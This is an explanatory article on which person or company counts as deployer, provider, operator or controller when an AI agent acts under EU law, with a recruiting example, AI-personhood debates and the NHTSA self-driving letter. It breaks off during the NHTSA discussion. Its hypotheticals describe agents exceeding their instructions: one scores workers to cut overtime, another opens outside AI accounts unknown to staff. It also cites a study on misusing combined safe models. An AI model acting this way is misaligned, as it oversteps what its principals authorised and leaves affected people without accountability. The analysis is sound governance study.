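# Who counts as the deployer, operator, controller or decision-maker when an AI agent acts?

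## What do words like "deployer" and "decision-maker" do in a law, and why do AI agents strain them?

A role term is a word in a law that names who bears a duty or holds a power. Examples include "driver" in road traffic law, "employer" in employment law, and "deployer", "operator" and "controller" in laws on software and data. In the law that governs public officials, the "decision-maker" is the person or body to whom a statute gives the power to decide a matter. Legislators usually attach a duty, such as keeping records, to a defined role rather than to everyone, so a court or regulator handling a complaint has to work out who filled the role before asking whether anyone broke the rule.

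AI agents make that first step harder. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing its own sub-tasks and using tools such as email, databases or payment services. Businesses already use agents to answer customers, pay invoices and sort job applications. A person or company always sets up or runs the agent, but often isn't directly involved in the action that matters. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier scholarship that the EU's 2024 AI Act assumes fixed roles, and that this assumption is under strain once systems adapt, delegate and act through chains of tools.

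### Status and function

Most definitions of a role term combine two conditions, both of which must be met. The status condition specifies who or what can fill the role, such as a human, a company or a named official. The function condition specifies what they must do to fill it. A taxi passenger has the right status to be the driver but doesn't meet the function condition, because somebody else is driving.

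The European Commission's *Article 3*, a page of its online edition of the AI Act, defines a deployer as "a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that uses an AI system under its authority, unless the use is part of a personal, non-professional activity. AI agents strain this definition and that of the controller, the central role in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), at the same point.

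| Role term | Status condition | Function condition |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer (EU AI Act) | A human, a legal person such as a company, a public authority, an agency or another body | Uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional ends |
| Controller (GDPR) | The same list | Determines, alone or jointly with others, the purposes and means of processing personal data |

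The words "other body" look like an opening for something that is neither a human nor a company. Most of that opening closes in the European Commission's *Recital 13*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. There the legislators wrote of any natural or legal person, "including" a public authority, agency or other body, which makes the bodies on the list examples of persons and not an addition to them. Recitals guide interpretation and do not bind. (The word deployer itself had little history to draw on: Yesiltuna (2026) traced its only earlier use in EU law to a recital of the Payment Services Directive.)

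Statutes that give powers to officials can set a much narrower status condition. If the power belongs to a minister, the condition excludes almost all people as well as all machines.

### Natural and legal persons

Lawyers call a human being a natural person. A legal person is a non-human entity, such as a company, that can hold rights and duties under the law. In *Should AIs be people too?*, Brakel (2026) says a legal person can usually own property, open a bank account, sue and be sued, and must pay taxes and keep its contracts. Brakel writes for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, and opposes personhood for AI. He dates the first modern corporate example to the Dutch East India Company in 1602. Rivers and lagoons have since received some form of legal personhood.

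The law can treat something as a person even if it has no mind. In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, said that corporations are treated as persons because it is convenient for making contracts and owning property, and because it "advances social goals". A legislature could therefore extend the same status to AI agents if it found that convenient.

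No legal system appears to recognise AI systems as legal persons. The EU AI Act defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" and treats it as a thing that persons supply and use. In the United States, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), current law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons, and four states (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) have banned ever doing so. The Utah Legislature (2024) defined legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual, or of a person other than an individual, and barred government bodies from granting or recognising either kind in artificial intelligence. These laws change little for now because AI systems did not have legal personhood before. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that their main effect is to stop judges from creating it through case law.

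The nearest thing to an exception is a bill in Argentina, where President Javier Milei's government has asked Congress to create the "non-human corporation", a company that AI agents or robots would run and that could sign contracts and hold assets with no human shareholders. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that even the most autonomous form would need a human legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. On that account, the company would be the legal person, and the agents would run it much as directors do now. ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) describes the bill more broadly, as giving legal personality to AI itself, and cites experts who call it an unprecedented leap.

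A Senate committee was still hearing witnesses on the bill in August 2026, according to Senado de la Nación's *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General*. The committee's vice-president, Daniel Bensusán, warned in La Arena's *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA* (2026) that nobody would answer for harm done by such companies. If the promoter's liability covers only obligations at formation, it does not obviously address that concern. The bill was still pending in late September.

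### How an AI agent works

Nearly every current agent is built around a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. On its own, the model can only produce text, so the agent's builder surrounds it with software that gives it a goal, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model's output may be an ordinary sentence or a request, in a fixed format, to run one of the tools, for instance to look up a name in a database. When the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the text the model works from, and runs the model again. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer, reaches a limit the builder set, or stops to ask a human.

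This loop lets the agent split a broad goal into sub-tasks and decide their order. The agent can also check the result of one step and retry, change its approach or pass the matter to a person. Nannini and colleagues treat the use of outside tools as the critical difference between an agent and a standalone language model, because tools let the agent change things outside the conversation, such as by sending an email, altering a record or making a payment.

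An agent's design determines how often a human approves its steps. Some agents ask for confirmation before every action, while others carry out the whole task and report at the end. Even "full autonomy", as Nannini and colleagues use the term, covers only the steps, and the goal still comes from outside. But that goal can be a single typed line that leads to hundreds of actions and contains almost nothing about how the agent should carry them out.

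One of the tools on the list can be another AI agent. When one agent calls or starts another to do part of a task, the second is a sub-agent. The sub-agent may run on a different model, have its own tools, belong to a different company and call further sub-agents.

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* acknowledges that "AI agent" has no legal definition and that people use the term for different kinds of artefact. It takes the preliminary view that the Act's definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model are enough to cover agents. If that is right, the Act applies to agents, but this does not settle who owes the duties.

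### The companies behind one agent

Several companies usually share the work of producing and running an agent. A model maker trains the language model and sells access to it. An agent builder adds the instructions, tools and surrounding software, and markets the product. The AI Act's term for this company is "downstream provider", which means a provider of an AI system that integrates a model, whether its own or someone else's. A business then buys the agent, connects it to its own records and gives it tasks. Tool suppliers run the services that the agent calls. For a recruitment agent, Nannini and colleagues list applicant-tracking systems such as Workday and Greenhouse, a calendar service, email and the employer's personnel database.

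One company can occupy several of these layers, or each layer can be a separate firm that has never dealt with most of the others. The model maker shapes the model's general behavior, the builder decides what the agent can access and when it must stop and ask, and the business supplies the data and the goal. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, found in its Tech Futures report on agentic AI that an agent's design affects how data protection law applies to it, including which data and tools it can access.

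The ICO says that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. But it also says that agents bring new risks, including difficulty in determining which parties in the supply chain are controllers and which are processors (parties that handle personal data on a controller's behalf). So although some organisation is responsible, it may be hard to establish which one, and for what.

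### Where the two conditions come apart

An AI agent can meet a function condition, such as by screening an applicant or granting a refund, but fail the status condition because it is not a person. The people and companies around it have the status, but it can seem that none of them performed the function. If none of them did, there is an accountability gap, because the event that a duty covers has occurred but nobody meets the definition of the party who bears that duty.

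Companies once posed a similar problem, since a company cannot itself read or sign a letter. Lawyers solved it through attribution, the legal step by which one party's act counts as another's, so that what employees do in the course of their jobs counts as the company's doing. The law could likewise treat an agent's output as the act of whoever runs it. Brakel argues that the two cases differ because every corporate decision traces back to an identifiable human director, while an agent can take consequential actions that no human specifically authorised. The claim about companies is surely too strong, since large firms make plenty of decisions that no director ever hears of, but the claim about agents is more convincing. An employee who acts for a company is a natural person who can also hold duties, whereas there may be no such person behind an agent's action.

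Commentators disagree about how much trouble this causes. Brakel holds that current law treats AI systems as tools and makes the companies that create them answerable. But a guest article in AI Frontiers argues that when an advanced agent causes harm on its own, it might be difficult to show that any specific person or company was at fault. Bans on AI personhood rule out holding the AI itself responsible, but they leave open which person or company is. Cody Maynard, an Oklahoma legislator who proposed such a ban, told SAN that the aim was to keep companies from shifting the blame for accidents on to the AI.

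How much AI agents strain a legal role depends largely on the verb in its function condition. In the AI Act, a provider is someone who develops an AI system or "has" one developed, so a company can be a provider through work that others did. "Using" a system "under its authority" describes a relation to the system at least as much as an activity. "Determines" and "decides" sound more like things somebody must do, so the distance between the human and the agent's work is harder to ignore.

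### The recruiting example

Suppose a retailer buys a recruiting agent from a vendor, which built it on another company's language model. A manager at the retailer gives the agent one instruction, to fill a vacancy by Friday. The agent writes its own screening criteria, scores 400 CVs and calls another firm's background-check agent. It then rejects 370 people and invites 30, and the manager sees only those 30.

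Nannini and colleagues include screening CVs, ranking candidates, scheduling interviews and drafting rejection emails among the ordinary tasks of a recruitment agent.

Everyone involved can truthfully attribute the rejections to someone or something else. The manager set a goal and a deadline but wrote none of the criteria. The retailer bought a product and used it as intended. The vendor's engineers built an agent that could write screening criteria, but they did not write these. The model company supplied a general-purpose model and was not hiring anyone. The background-check firm's agent acted because another agent called it. Any of the 370 applicants who wants to complain must first identify who owed them a duty, and there are at least five possibilities: the manager and four companies.

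## Who is the "provider" and who the "deployer" of an AI agent under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act divides most of its duties between the provider, which develops an AI system and releases it, and the deployer, which uses it. The Act's collective term for these and other parties in the supply chain is "operator". In the recruiting example, the vendor would usually be the provider and the retailer the deployer. These roles are less clear when the retailer adapts the agent or when the agent takes on work that neither company planned.

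The distinction between provider and deployer matters most for high-risk systems, the Act's category for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. The provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), written for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), lists requirements that include risk management, data governance, technical documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The deployer's duties, in Article 26, are lighter. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief for the Mila institute in Quebec, describes the core duties as using the system according to the provider's instructions and monitoring it for risks.

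### From "user" to "deployer"

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 used the term "user", which the European Parliament changed to "deployer". According to Wolters Kluwer's *Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, Parliament made the change because "user" could cause confusion, since in most cases the user of a product is not responsible for its compliance. Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023, and the Official Journal published them in January 2024 as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

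The definition of the deployer hardly changed during the negotiations. "Any natural or legal person" became "a natural or legal person", and the phrase about authority stayed the same. Legislators responded to the arrival of large language models in other parts of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by its research service, lists a new chapter on general-purpose models among the changes. The Act was therefore updated for the models inside today's agents, but it kept the 2021 test for who is using them.

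For agents, the new label "deployer" is still better than "user" because it more clearly identifies whoever put the agent to work. In everyday speech, the "user" of a recruiting agent might be the manager who types the instruction, or even an applicant who answers its questions in a chat window.

### Is an agent an "AI system"?

The definitions of "provider" and "deployer" both depend on there being an AI system, and the Act never mentions agents. The European Commission's preliminary view is that the existing definitions are enough. It reasons that an agent will typically contain at least one general-purpose AI model and will usually have some form of interface, which makes the whole a system and not just a model.

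Nannini and colleagues are less tentative and find that an agent meets every element of the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). The words "varying levels of autonomy" cover both an agent that asks before each action and one that never asks. "Adaptiveness after deployment" covers an agent that stores memories or adjusts to feedback. The system's outputs must also be able to influence "physical or virtual environments", as they do when an agent sends emails or edits a database. The paper argues that legislators deliberately did not mention agents by name, because a definition based on function doesn't need rewriting each time developers change their designs.

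This part of the debate seems close to settled. The main consequence is that one agent usually involves two regulated things, the model and the system built on it, each with its own provider. The company that trained the model has duties under the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. The company that turned it into an agent has a system provider's duties, which become heavy if the system is high-risk.

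### What makes a company the provider

Under Article 3(3), a provider must meet the same status condition as a deployer. It must also meet a function condition that has two parts, one about making the system and one about releasing it.

A company is a provider if it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service, in either case under its own name or trademark. "Placing on the market" means first supplying the system in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. "Putting into service" means supplying the system for first use, either to a deployer or for the company's own use.

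Because the Act's wording covers own use, a company that builds an agent only for in-house use is still a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of an organisation that develops a chatbot and puts it into service for itself. That organisation is the provider, and if it then uses the chatbot, it is also the deployer. The Act also covers companies outside the EU if their system's output is used there, although incidental or unforeseeable use by others downstream should not be enough on its own to bring a foreign provider under the Act.

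An agent's autonomy does little to change who fills these roles. A provider does what the definition requires before the agent starts acting, and usually puts its brand name on the product.

### "Under its authority"

The deployer's function condition is harder to apply, because it concerns the period in which the agent is working. "Using" is a broad term, so the condition depends mostly on the words "under its authority". The Commission's July 2026 guidelines are mainly about Article 50, which requires providers and deployers to tell people about certain uses of AI, but paragraph 12 explains the general definition. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

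On the European Commission's reading, a deployer has authority over a system if it takes responsibility for the decision to deploy it and for how it is actually used, including its outputs. The deployer doesn't necessarily need technical control over how the system operates, as long as it decides how and for what purposes to use it.

Under the Commission's reading of "authority", the deployer is the business that chose to use the agent. A business that rents an agent typically cannot inspect the model, and the agent may run on someone else's servers. If authority meant technical control, the deployer might instead be the vendor that hosts the agent, or there might be no deployer at all.

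Explaining authority as "assuming responsibility" is slightly circular, because the point of identifying the deployer is to learn who is responsible. A company could hardly avoid the role by declaring that it assumes no responsibility. The test works only if we read it in light of its last part, as a factual question about who decided the purposes and manner of use.

Even so, an agent takes over much of the "how". The manager in the recruiting example wrote no screening criteria and might say that nobody at the retailer decided how to use the agent. The best reply is that how a business uses an agent differs from how the agent carries out its work. The retailer chose, perhaps without much thought, to use the agent in a way that let it reject applicants without showing them to anyone. This reply gets weaker as instructions get broader. A company that told an agent to "run personnel" would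 have decided very little beyond using it.

According to the guidelines, employees who act under a company's instructions and control are not themselves deployers. A company also remains the deployer when contractors or freelancers operate the system on its behalf and under its responsibility. But a company that commissions an advertisement is not a deployer of the agency's AI tools if it has no say in whether and how the agency uses them. An online platform that only passes on AI-generated content is not a deployer either.

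### Saying whom the agent acts for

A person affected by an agent's work may not know any of these companies. Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission interprets this to mean that providers must design agents to disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting, considering "the delegation of authority and accountability for the consequences of their actions". A provider that cannot tell in advance when its agent will interact with people should design it to identify itself wherever such interaction is reasonably likely.

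This is probably the most useful official statement on agents so far for someone trying to work out whom to complain to, but the requirement to name a principal comes from non-binding guidance. The duty in Article 50(1) itself is only to make people aware that they are interacting with AI. The named principal also won't always be a deployer, since a consumer whose agent books a restaurant table is acting in a personal capacity and so falls outside the definition. And the duty doesn't cover exchanges between AI systems whose outputs are not meant to reach a human, so agents further back in a chain can stay anonymous.

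### How a deployer becomes a provider

The roles can change after the sale. Under Article 25(1), which the European Commission's *Article 25* prints as amended in 2026, a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently;
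- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that leaves it high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system but must help the new provider. The 2026 amendments specify that this help includes adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The original provider doesn't have to help if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

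Article 3(12) defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. A vendor's marketing can therefore determine who the provider is. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a system as intended for high-risk uses if its provider presents it as broadly applicable without consistently excluding those uses. Excluding high-risk uses in the small print is not enough if the rest of the provider's presentation promotes them.

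Suppose a shop uses a general office agent to screen job applicants. If the vendor advertised the agent as good for any office task, the vendor was already the provider of a high-risk system and the shop is only a deployer. If the vendor consistently ruled out recruitment, the shop has changed the agent's intended purpose and becomes the provider. The shop would then face a conformity assessment for software it did not write, and the vendor would not have to help. This protects vendors that sincerely rule out a use, but it puts the heaviest duties on the party least able to perform them. It might be better seen as a strong reason not to use the agent for recruitment.

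The second trigger is substantial modification, which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the original provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. Schnurr also gives the example of a retailer whose system ranks outside candidates for entry-level jobs. The personnel department then feeds it performance reviews and attendance data so that it can assess existing staff for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. Schnurr thinks this is likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer a provider.

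He then simplifies the example, and the answers become less certain. The retailer might use the system for all its vacancies and not just entry-level ones, retrain it on the latest year of applications, or adjust the scoring weights through a settings page the vendor supplies. Or the vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer one. Any of these changes could alter who gets an interview. Whether they count depends partly on how broad the vendor's original assessment was. Schnurr points out that this gives vendors a strategic choice, because a broad assessment takes them more work at the start but saves their customers work later.

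The lower end is also uncertain. A company might give all its employees a general-purpose assistant, which personnel staff use to summarise CVs and compare candidates' skills while still ranking the candidates by hand. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this connects the assistant closely enough to recruitment to make the company a provider. He warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers of high-risk systems. CERRE's project received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an obvious interest in a high threshold. However, the paper presents the views as Schnurr's own, and the worry is reasonable on its merits.

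### An agent that drifts into a high-risk use

All three triggers are actions by a person or company, but an agent can bring about a similar result without any such action. Suppose the retailer also licenses an office agent for scheduling and correspondence, and its vendor has carefully excluded personnel decisions. A warehouse manager asks the agent to reduce overtime costs by a tenth. The agent finds the attendance records, scores each worker and starts moving shifts away from those with low scores. Nobody chose this use, but evaluating workers in order to manage them is one of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act.

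Article 25(1) doesn't obviously apply. The vendor's documents haven't changed, so neither has the intended purpose. The manager asked for lower costs and said nothing about scoring people. The agent did the scoring, but it lacks the legal status to be a deployer or a third party. Under the European Commission's draft classification guidelines, whether a system is high-risk depends only on its intended purpose, not on what it ends up doing.

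So the retailer is still the deployer, but because the system is not high-risk, the duties in Article 26 don't apply and the role comes with almost no obligations. Schnurr reaches a similar conclusion about general-purpose agents that enter high-risk areas on their own. He calls Article 25(1)(c), the provision on changed purposes, "not well-suited" to systems whose effective purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and asks the Commission to explain how the agent's provider and the business it operates in should share responsibility.

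The Commission's draft partly closes this gap. If the vendor had sold the agent as suitable for any use, personnel decisions would have counted as part of its intended purpose from the start, and the agent would have been a high-risk system with both a provider and a deployer. The gap remains for customers of vendors that avoid such broad claims.

One could also argue that the retailer changes the purpose once it learns about the scores and lets the agent continue. The July guidelines give this some support, since authority extends to how the system is used and to its outputs. But this reading would give managers a reason not to check what the agent is doing.

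If an agent was high-risk from the beginning, the question is whether drift in its behaviour amounts to a substantial modification. The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn, as long as the provider settled the changes in advance and documented them. For other changes, Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. On that view, the burden stays with the provider, who should not be selling such an agent. Schnurr suggests a milder approach of checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification.

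### A sub-agent started at run time

Sub-agents raise another form of the problem, because the system may not reach its final form until the agent is running. How well the provider and deployer roles fit depends on where the sub-agent comes from.

If the vendor built the sub-agents into its product, the vendor is the provider of the whole system and the customer is the deployer. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category by splitting a system into parts that seem harmless on their own. When several AI systems jointly influence an individual decision, regulators are to treat them as one system, and the draft expressly extends this to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. Functions that are genuinely separable and purely procedural can still qualify for an exemption.

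A sub-agent may instead belong to an independent firm, like the background-check agent in the recruiting example. The Commission's advertising example seems the closest guide. If the retailer receives a report and has no say in whether or how the firm uses AI to write it, the firm deploys its own agent. The retailer still deploys the recruiting agent and is responsible for what that agent does with the report.

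The hardest case is one in which the agent itself engages an outside AI service. It opens an account in the retailer's name, writes the instructions and uploads the applicants' files, and no human at the retailer knows that the service exists. The retailer still seems to be using the service, since it supplies the data, pays the bill and gets the results. But the agent made "the decision to deploy", unless the retailer's earlier permission to engage other services counts as that decision, which it probably does. This reading resembles the Commission's treatment of contractors, under which the company remains the deployer. The analogy is imperfect because the contractors in the guidelines are people working under the company's control.

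Identifying the provider of the combination is harder still. Under the draft, regulators are to treat the linked agents as one system, but the draft doesn't specify who provided that system. The vendor never developed the combination, the company behind the outside service didn't know its service was part of one, and the retailer didn't put its name on anything. One might choose the vendor because it sold an agent that can recruit others, or the retailer because it turned a general service to a high-risk purpose.

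Schnurr finds the same uncertainty in a hospital where people, not agents, connected the systems. One vendor's software scores patients' risk before surgery. Two other vendors' systems use that score, one to advise on anaesthesia and the other to set the threshold for alarms on the ward. When the first vendor recalibrates its score, the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system. No single product has undergone a substantial modification, and it is not obvious who should be responsible for the change in the combined system.

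Article 25(4) also fits run-time assembly badly. It requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies an AI system, model, tool or service for that system. The agreement must set out the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model. The drafters evidently assumed that the provider would pick its suppliers before selling the product. An agent that picks a supplier in the middle of a task can accept standard terms of service, but those are unlikely to promise the agent's vendor anything about failure modes or access for testing.

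### Do the existing roles cover agents?

Commentators who say that the Act's roles fail and those who say that they work are often talking about different things. Nannini and colleagues agree with earlier scholars that the Act's assumptions are under strain, but complain that this observation doesn't tell a company what to do. They say the provider should draw up an exhaustive inventory of what its agent can do, which data and systems it touches and whom it affects, and then work out which laws apply to each action. They see no need for a new role to do this.

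Osmond and Jego (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that the separation between provider and deployer "collapses" when a deployer takes an openly available language model, wraps it in software that lets it act repeatedly towards a goal, and gives it access to a live database. This fundamentally changes what the system can do, and in their view the Act offers no clear framework for the resulting behaviour.

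This example is weaker than it looks as an argument about definitions, because the Act allows one company to be both provider and deployer. A language model on its own is not an AI system. The company that adds the loop and the database access has developed a system, and if it puts that system into service under its own name for its own use, it holds both roles.

Their more general objection is that an agent works out its own route to a goal, so the original developer cannot foresee its individual steps, and a law built on "intended purpose" and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" will fail to cover them. The overtime example gives this objection some support. But Osmond and Jego also insist in the same paper that an agent's purpose is strictly bound by its instructions and the tools it can reach. If so, a provider can foresee the kinds of thing an agent might do even if it cannot predict each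 step, and that may be all a sensible risk assessment needs.

The criticism from Nugteren, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, seems better founded. The Act assumes that each provider can assess the risks within its own sphere of control, but this assumption fails when agents from different providers interact. Article 72(2) requires providers to analyse how their systems interact with others, but there is no mechanism for sharing the findings. Deployers also cannot specify or check how an agent behaves among other agents if its provider was never obliged to document that behaviour.

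*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, a 2024 paper by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, concerns someone who deliberately combines models. In one experiment, two language models that were each safe alone produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when combined, against under 3% separately. Nugteren cites this experiment in the brief and attributes the failure solely to interaction between the models. That explanation leaves out the person who combined them, who is not hard to fit into a legal role.

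A 2025 study by Zhang and others is more relevant. It tested whether AI methods could identify which agent in a group caused a task to fail, and at which step. The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Newer models may well do better. But even with full access to the records, human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and marked between 15% and 30% of cases as uncertain. Providers who can see only their own logs would find this harder.

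These problems affect how well providers and deployers can perform their duties, but in most chains each agent still has both a provider and a deployer. That does little to help someone harmed by the chain if every provider assessed its own agent correctly and the harm came from the combination of agents.

The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, predicts that the technical standards now in preparation "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents", as quoted by Nannini and colleagues. Nugteren reports the organisation's argument that autonomous action, tool use and coordination between agents may justify additions to the Act's list of high-risk uses. Neither criticism would change who the provider or deployer is. An addition to the list could still help a lot with the drifting agent, because a classification based on autonomy and tools would not depend on anyone's intended purpose.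 Nugteren supports the idea but notes that an agent that only queries a search engine is very different from one with access to financial systems.

### The timetable and the missing guidelines

Many of these questions have yet to come up in practice, because the duties behind them are not yet in force. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules on high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's timeline, updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

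| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| General provisions, including the definitions of provider and deployer, and the original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
| Most transparency duties in Article 50 | 2 August 2026 |
| Rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in products regulated under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

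*Article 96*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification. The draft classification guidelines of May 2026 mention that a separate text on Article 25 was in preparation, but by early December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have published guidelines on either subject. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the classification guidelines as a draft. Until the Commission finishes these texts, a company unsure whether it has become a provider can consult the Act, the July guidelines and its own lawyers.

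### The two roles in the recruiting example

Recruitment is one of the clearest high-risk uses, and the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as its example. The vendor built the recruiting agent and sells it under its own name for that purpose, so the vendor is the provider. The model company is the provider of a general-purpose model, not of the agent. Once the high-risk rules apply, the model company will need a written agreement with the vendor covering the information and access it must supply.

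The retailer is the deployer because it decided to use the agent for hiring and to let it reject applicants without human review. Under the Commission's reading of "authority", it doesn't matter that the agent wrote the criteria. The manager acted as the retailer's employee and is not a separate deployer, which rules out one of the five possible answers to who owed applicants a duty.

Whether the agent's criteria could amount to a substantial modification depends on what the vendor's conformity assessment covered. If it covered an agent that writes its own criteria for each vacancy, nothing has changed. If it covered only ranking against a profile that a human supplied, the agent is operating outside its assessment. Even then, Article 25 moves the provider's duties only to a party that makes the modification, and the retailer only set a deadline. The vendor would probably remain the provider,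 even though the system no longer matches its documents.

Many businesses put their own brand on software they buy. If the retailer renamed the agent after itself and showed it to applicants under that name, it would move from the lighter role of deployer to that of provider of a high-risk system, although its contract could leave the provider's duties with the vendor.

The background-check firm is the provider of its agent if it built the agent, and by the advertising analogy it is also the deployer. If its report influenced the rejections, the draft guidelines would have regulators treat the two agents as one high-risk system. The provider of that combined system is much harder to identify than the supplier of each agent, particularly if the recruiting agent found the firm by itself.

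From 2 December 2027, the retailer will have to tell applicants that a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, and some applicants will be able to ask the retailer for an explanation under Article 86. The Act offers much less to the 370 people turned down before then. If the agent corresponded with them directly, its provider should have designed it to disclose that it was an AI and that it was acting for the retailer.

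## What does "operator" mean when nobody is at the controls?

In everyday English, an operator is someone who works a machine, such as a crane. Laws and companies that deal with AI use the word in several other senses, some of which cover people who never touch the machine. Vehicle law shows most clearly what happens to the everyday sense, because legislators have spent more than a decade deciding who operates a self-driving car.

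### One word, several roles

The EU AI Act uses "operator" as a collective name for a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor (Article 3(8), European Commission online edition). According to *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), this lets the Act apply common provisions to all of them while giving each role its own obligations. Calling a company an operator in this sense therefore reveals very little about what it has to do. A company that holds several roles at once should meet the duties of each (*Recital 83*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

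Translation can also confuse the two terms. The German text of the Act, which is as authentic as the English, uses "Akteur" for the operator and "Betreiber" for the deployer, as Medienanstalt RLP's *Art. 3 Begriffsbestimmungen* (2025) shows. But the usual English translation of "Betreiber" is "operator". So the English version of DIHK's *Who needs to observe the rules of the AI regulation?*, a guide from the German chambers of commerce, tells businesses to work out whether they are "a provider or an operator", where the Act's English text has "deployer". The Austrian regulator RTR avoids the problem by calling the parties in Article 3(8) "actors".

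In AI companies' usage, "operator" can refer to the business behind an agent or to the agent itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the word for a company or individual that accesses its models through a programming interface, typically to build a product. OpenAI calls the same business a "developer", and in 2025 it sold an AI agent named Operator.

### Control over a risk

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a resolution with a draft regulation attached, is the most developed attempt to define an operator specifically for AI. It passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to Parliament's record of the vote. The resolution asked the Commission to propose a law but was not binding, and the EU never enacted the draft. The University of Vienna's *JURI recommendations on liability regime for AI* (2020) reports that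 the resolution's concepts came from Christiane Wendehorst's work on strict operator liability.

The draft defined two kinds of operator. A front-end operator is a person or company that has "a degree of control over a risk" arising from the system's operation and benefits from that operation. A back-end operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and an essential support service, so it also has some control over the risk. The front-end operator is usually the one who decides to use the system, but the European Parliament recognised that the back-end operator may have more control over the risk, especially when it keeps updating an autonomous system.

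Neither definition requires anyone to work the machine or choose its individual actions. Parliament compared the operator to the owner of a car, who is responsible for the risk of keeping it on the road. Such a definition is much easier to apply to an agent than one based on "driving" or "deciding", because an agent can take over the decisions while whoever set it going remains responsible for the risk.

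The draft also would have barred all operators from defending themselves by arguing that an autonomous activity of the system caused the harm. Operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable, meaning liable even without fault, and would have had to carry insurance. Operators of other systems could have avoided liability by proving that they had taken due care, which meant choosing a suitable system, putting it into operation properly, monitoring it and installing updates. If there were several operators, the victim could have claimed the full amount from any of them, and they would then have divided the cost according to how much control each had.

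The weak point is the definition of control, which covers "any action of an operator" that influences how the system operates, including by determining its input. This is circular, because recognising such an action requires already knowing who the operator is. It is also extremely wide, because a great many people influence what an AI system does. Requiring control over a *risk* narrows the definition somewhat, but the draft gave courts no threshold for how much control is enough.

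### When the US road-safety agency called a computer the driver

On 4 February 2016, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration answered a letter from Google, which was designing a car with no steering wheel or pedals. Google had asked who counted as the driver in a car that no occupant could steer. Federal standards for vehicle design refer repeatedly to the driver, requiring, for example, that a control be within the driver's reach or a warning light be visible to the driver. The regulations define the driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system".

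Google suggested that NHTSA could treat "driver" as meaningless for such a car, apply the word to the self-driving system, or apply it to whoever sat in the front left seat. It proposed using different readings for different rules. NHTSA (2016) applied the word to the self-driving system. It reasoned that no occupant could meet the definition, because none would be able to drive the car, so the word better fit "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". It read "operator" the same way because it had long used the two words interchangeably.

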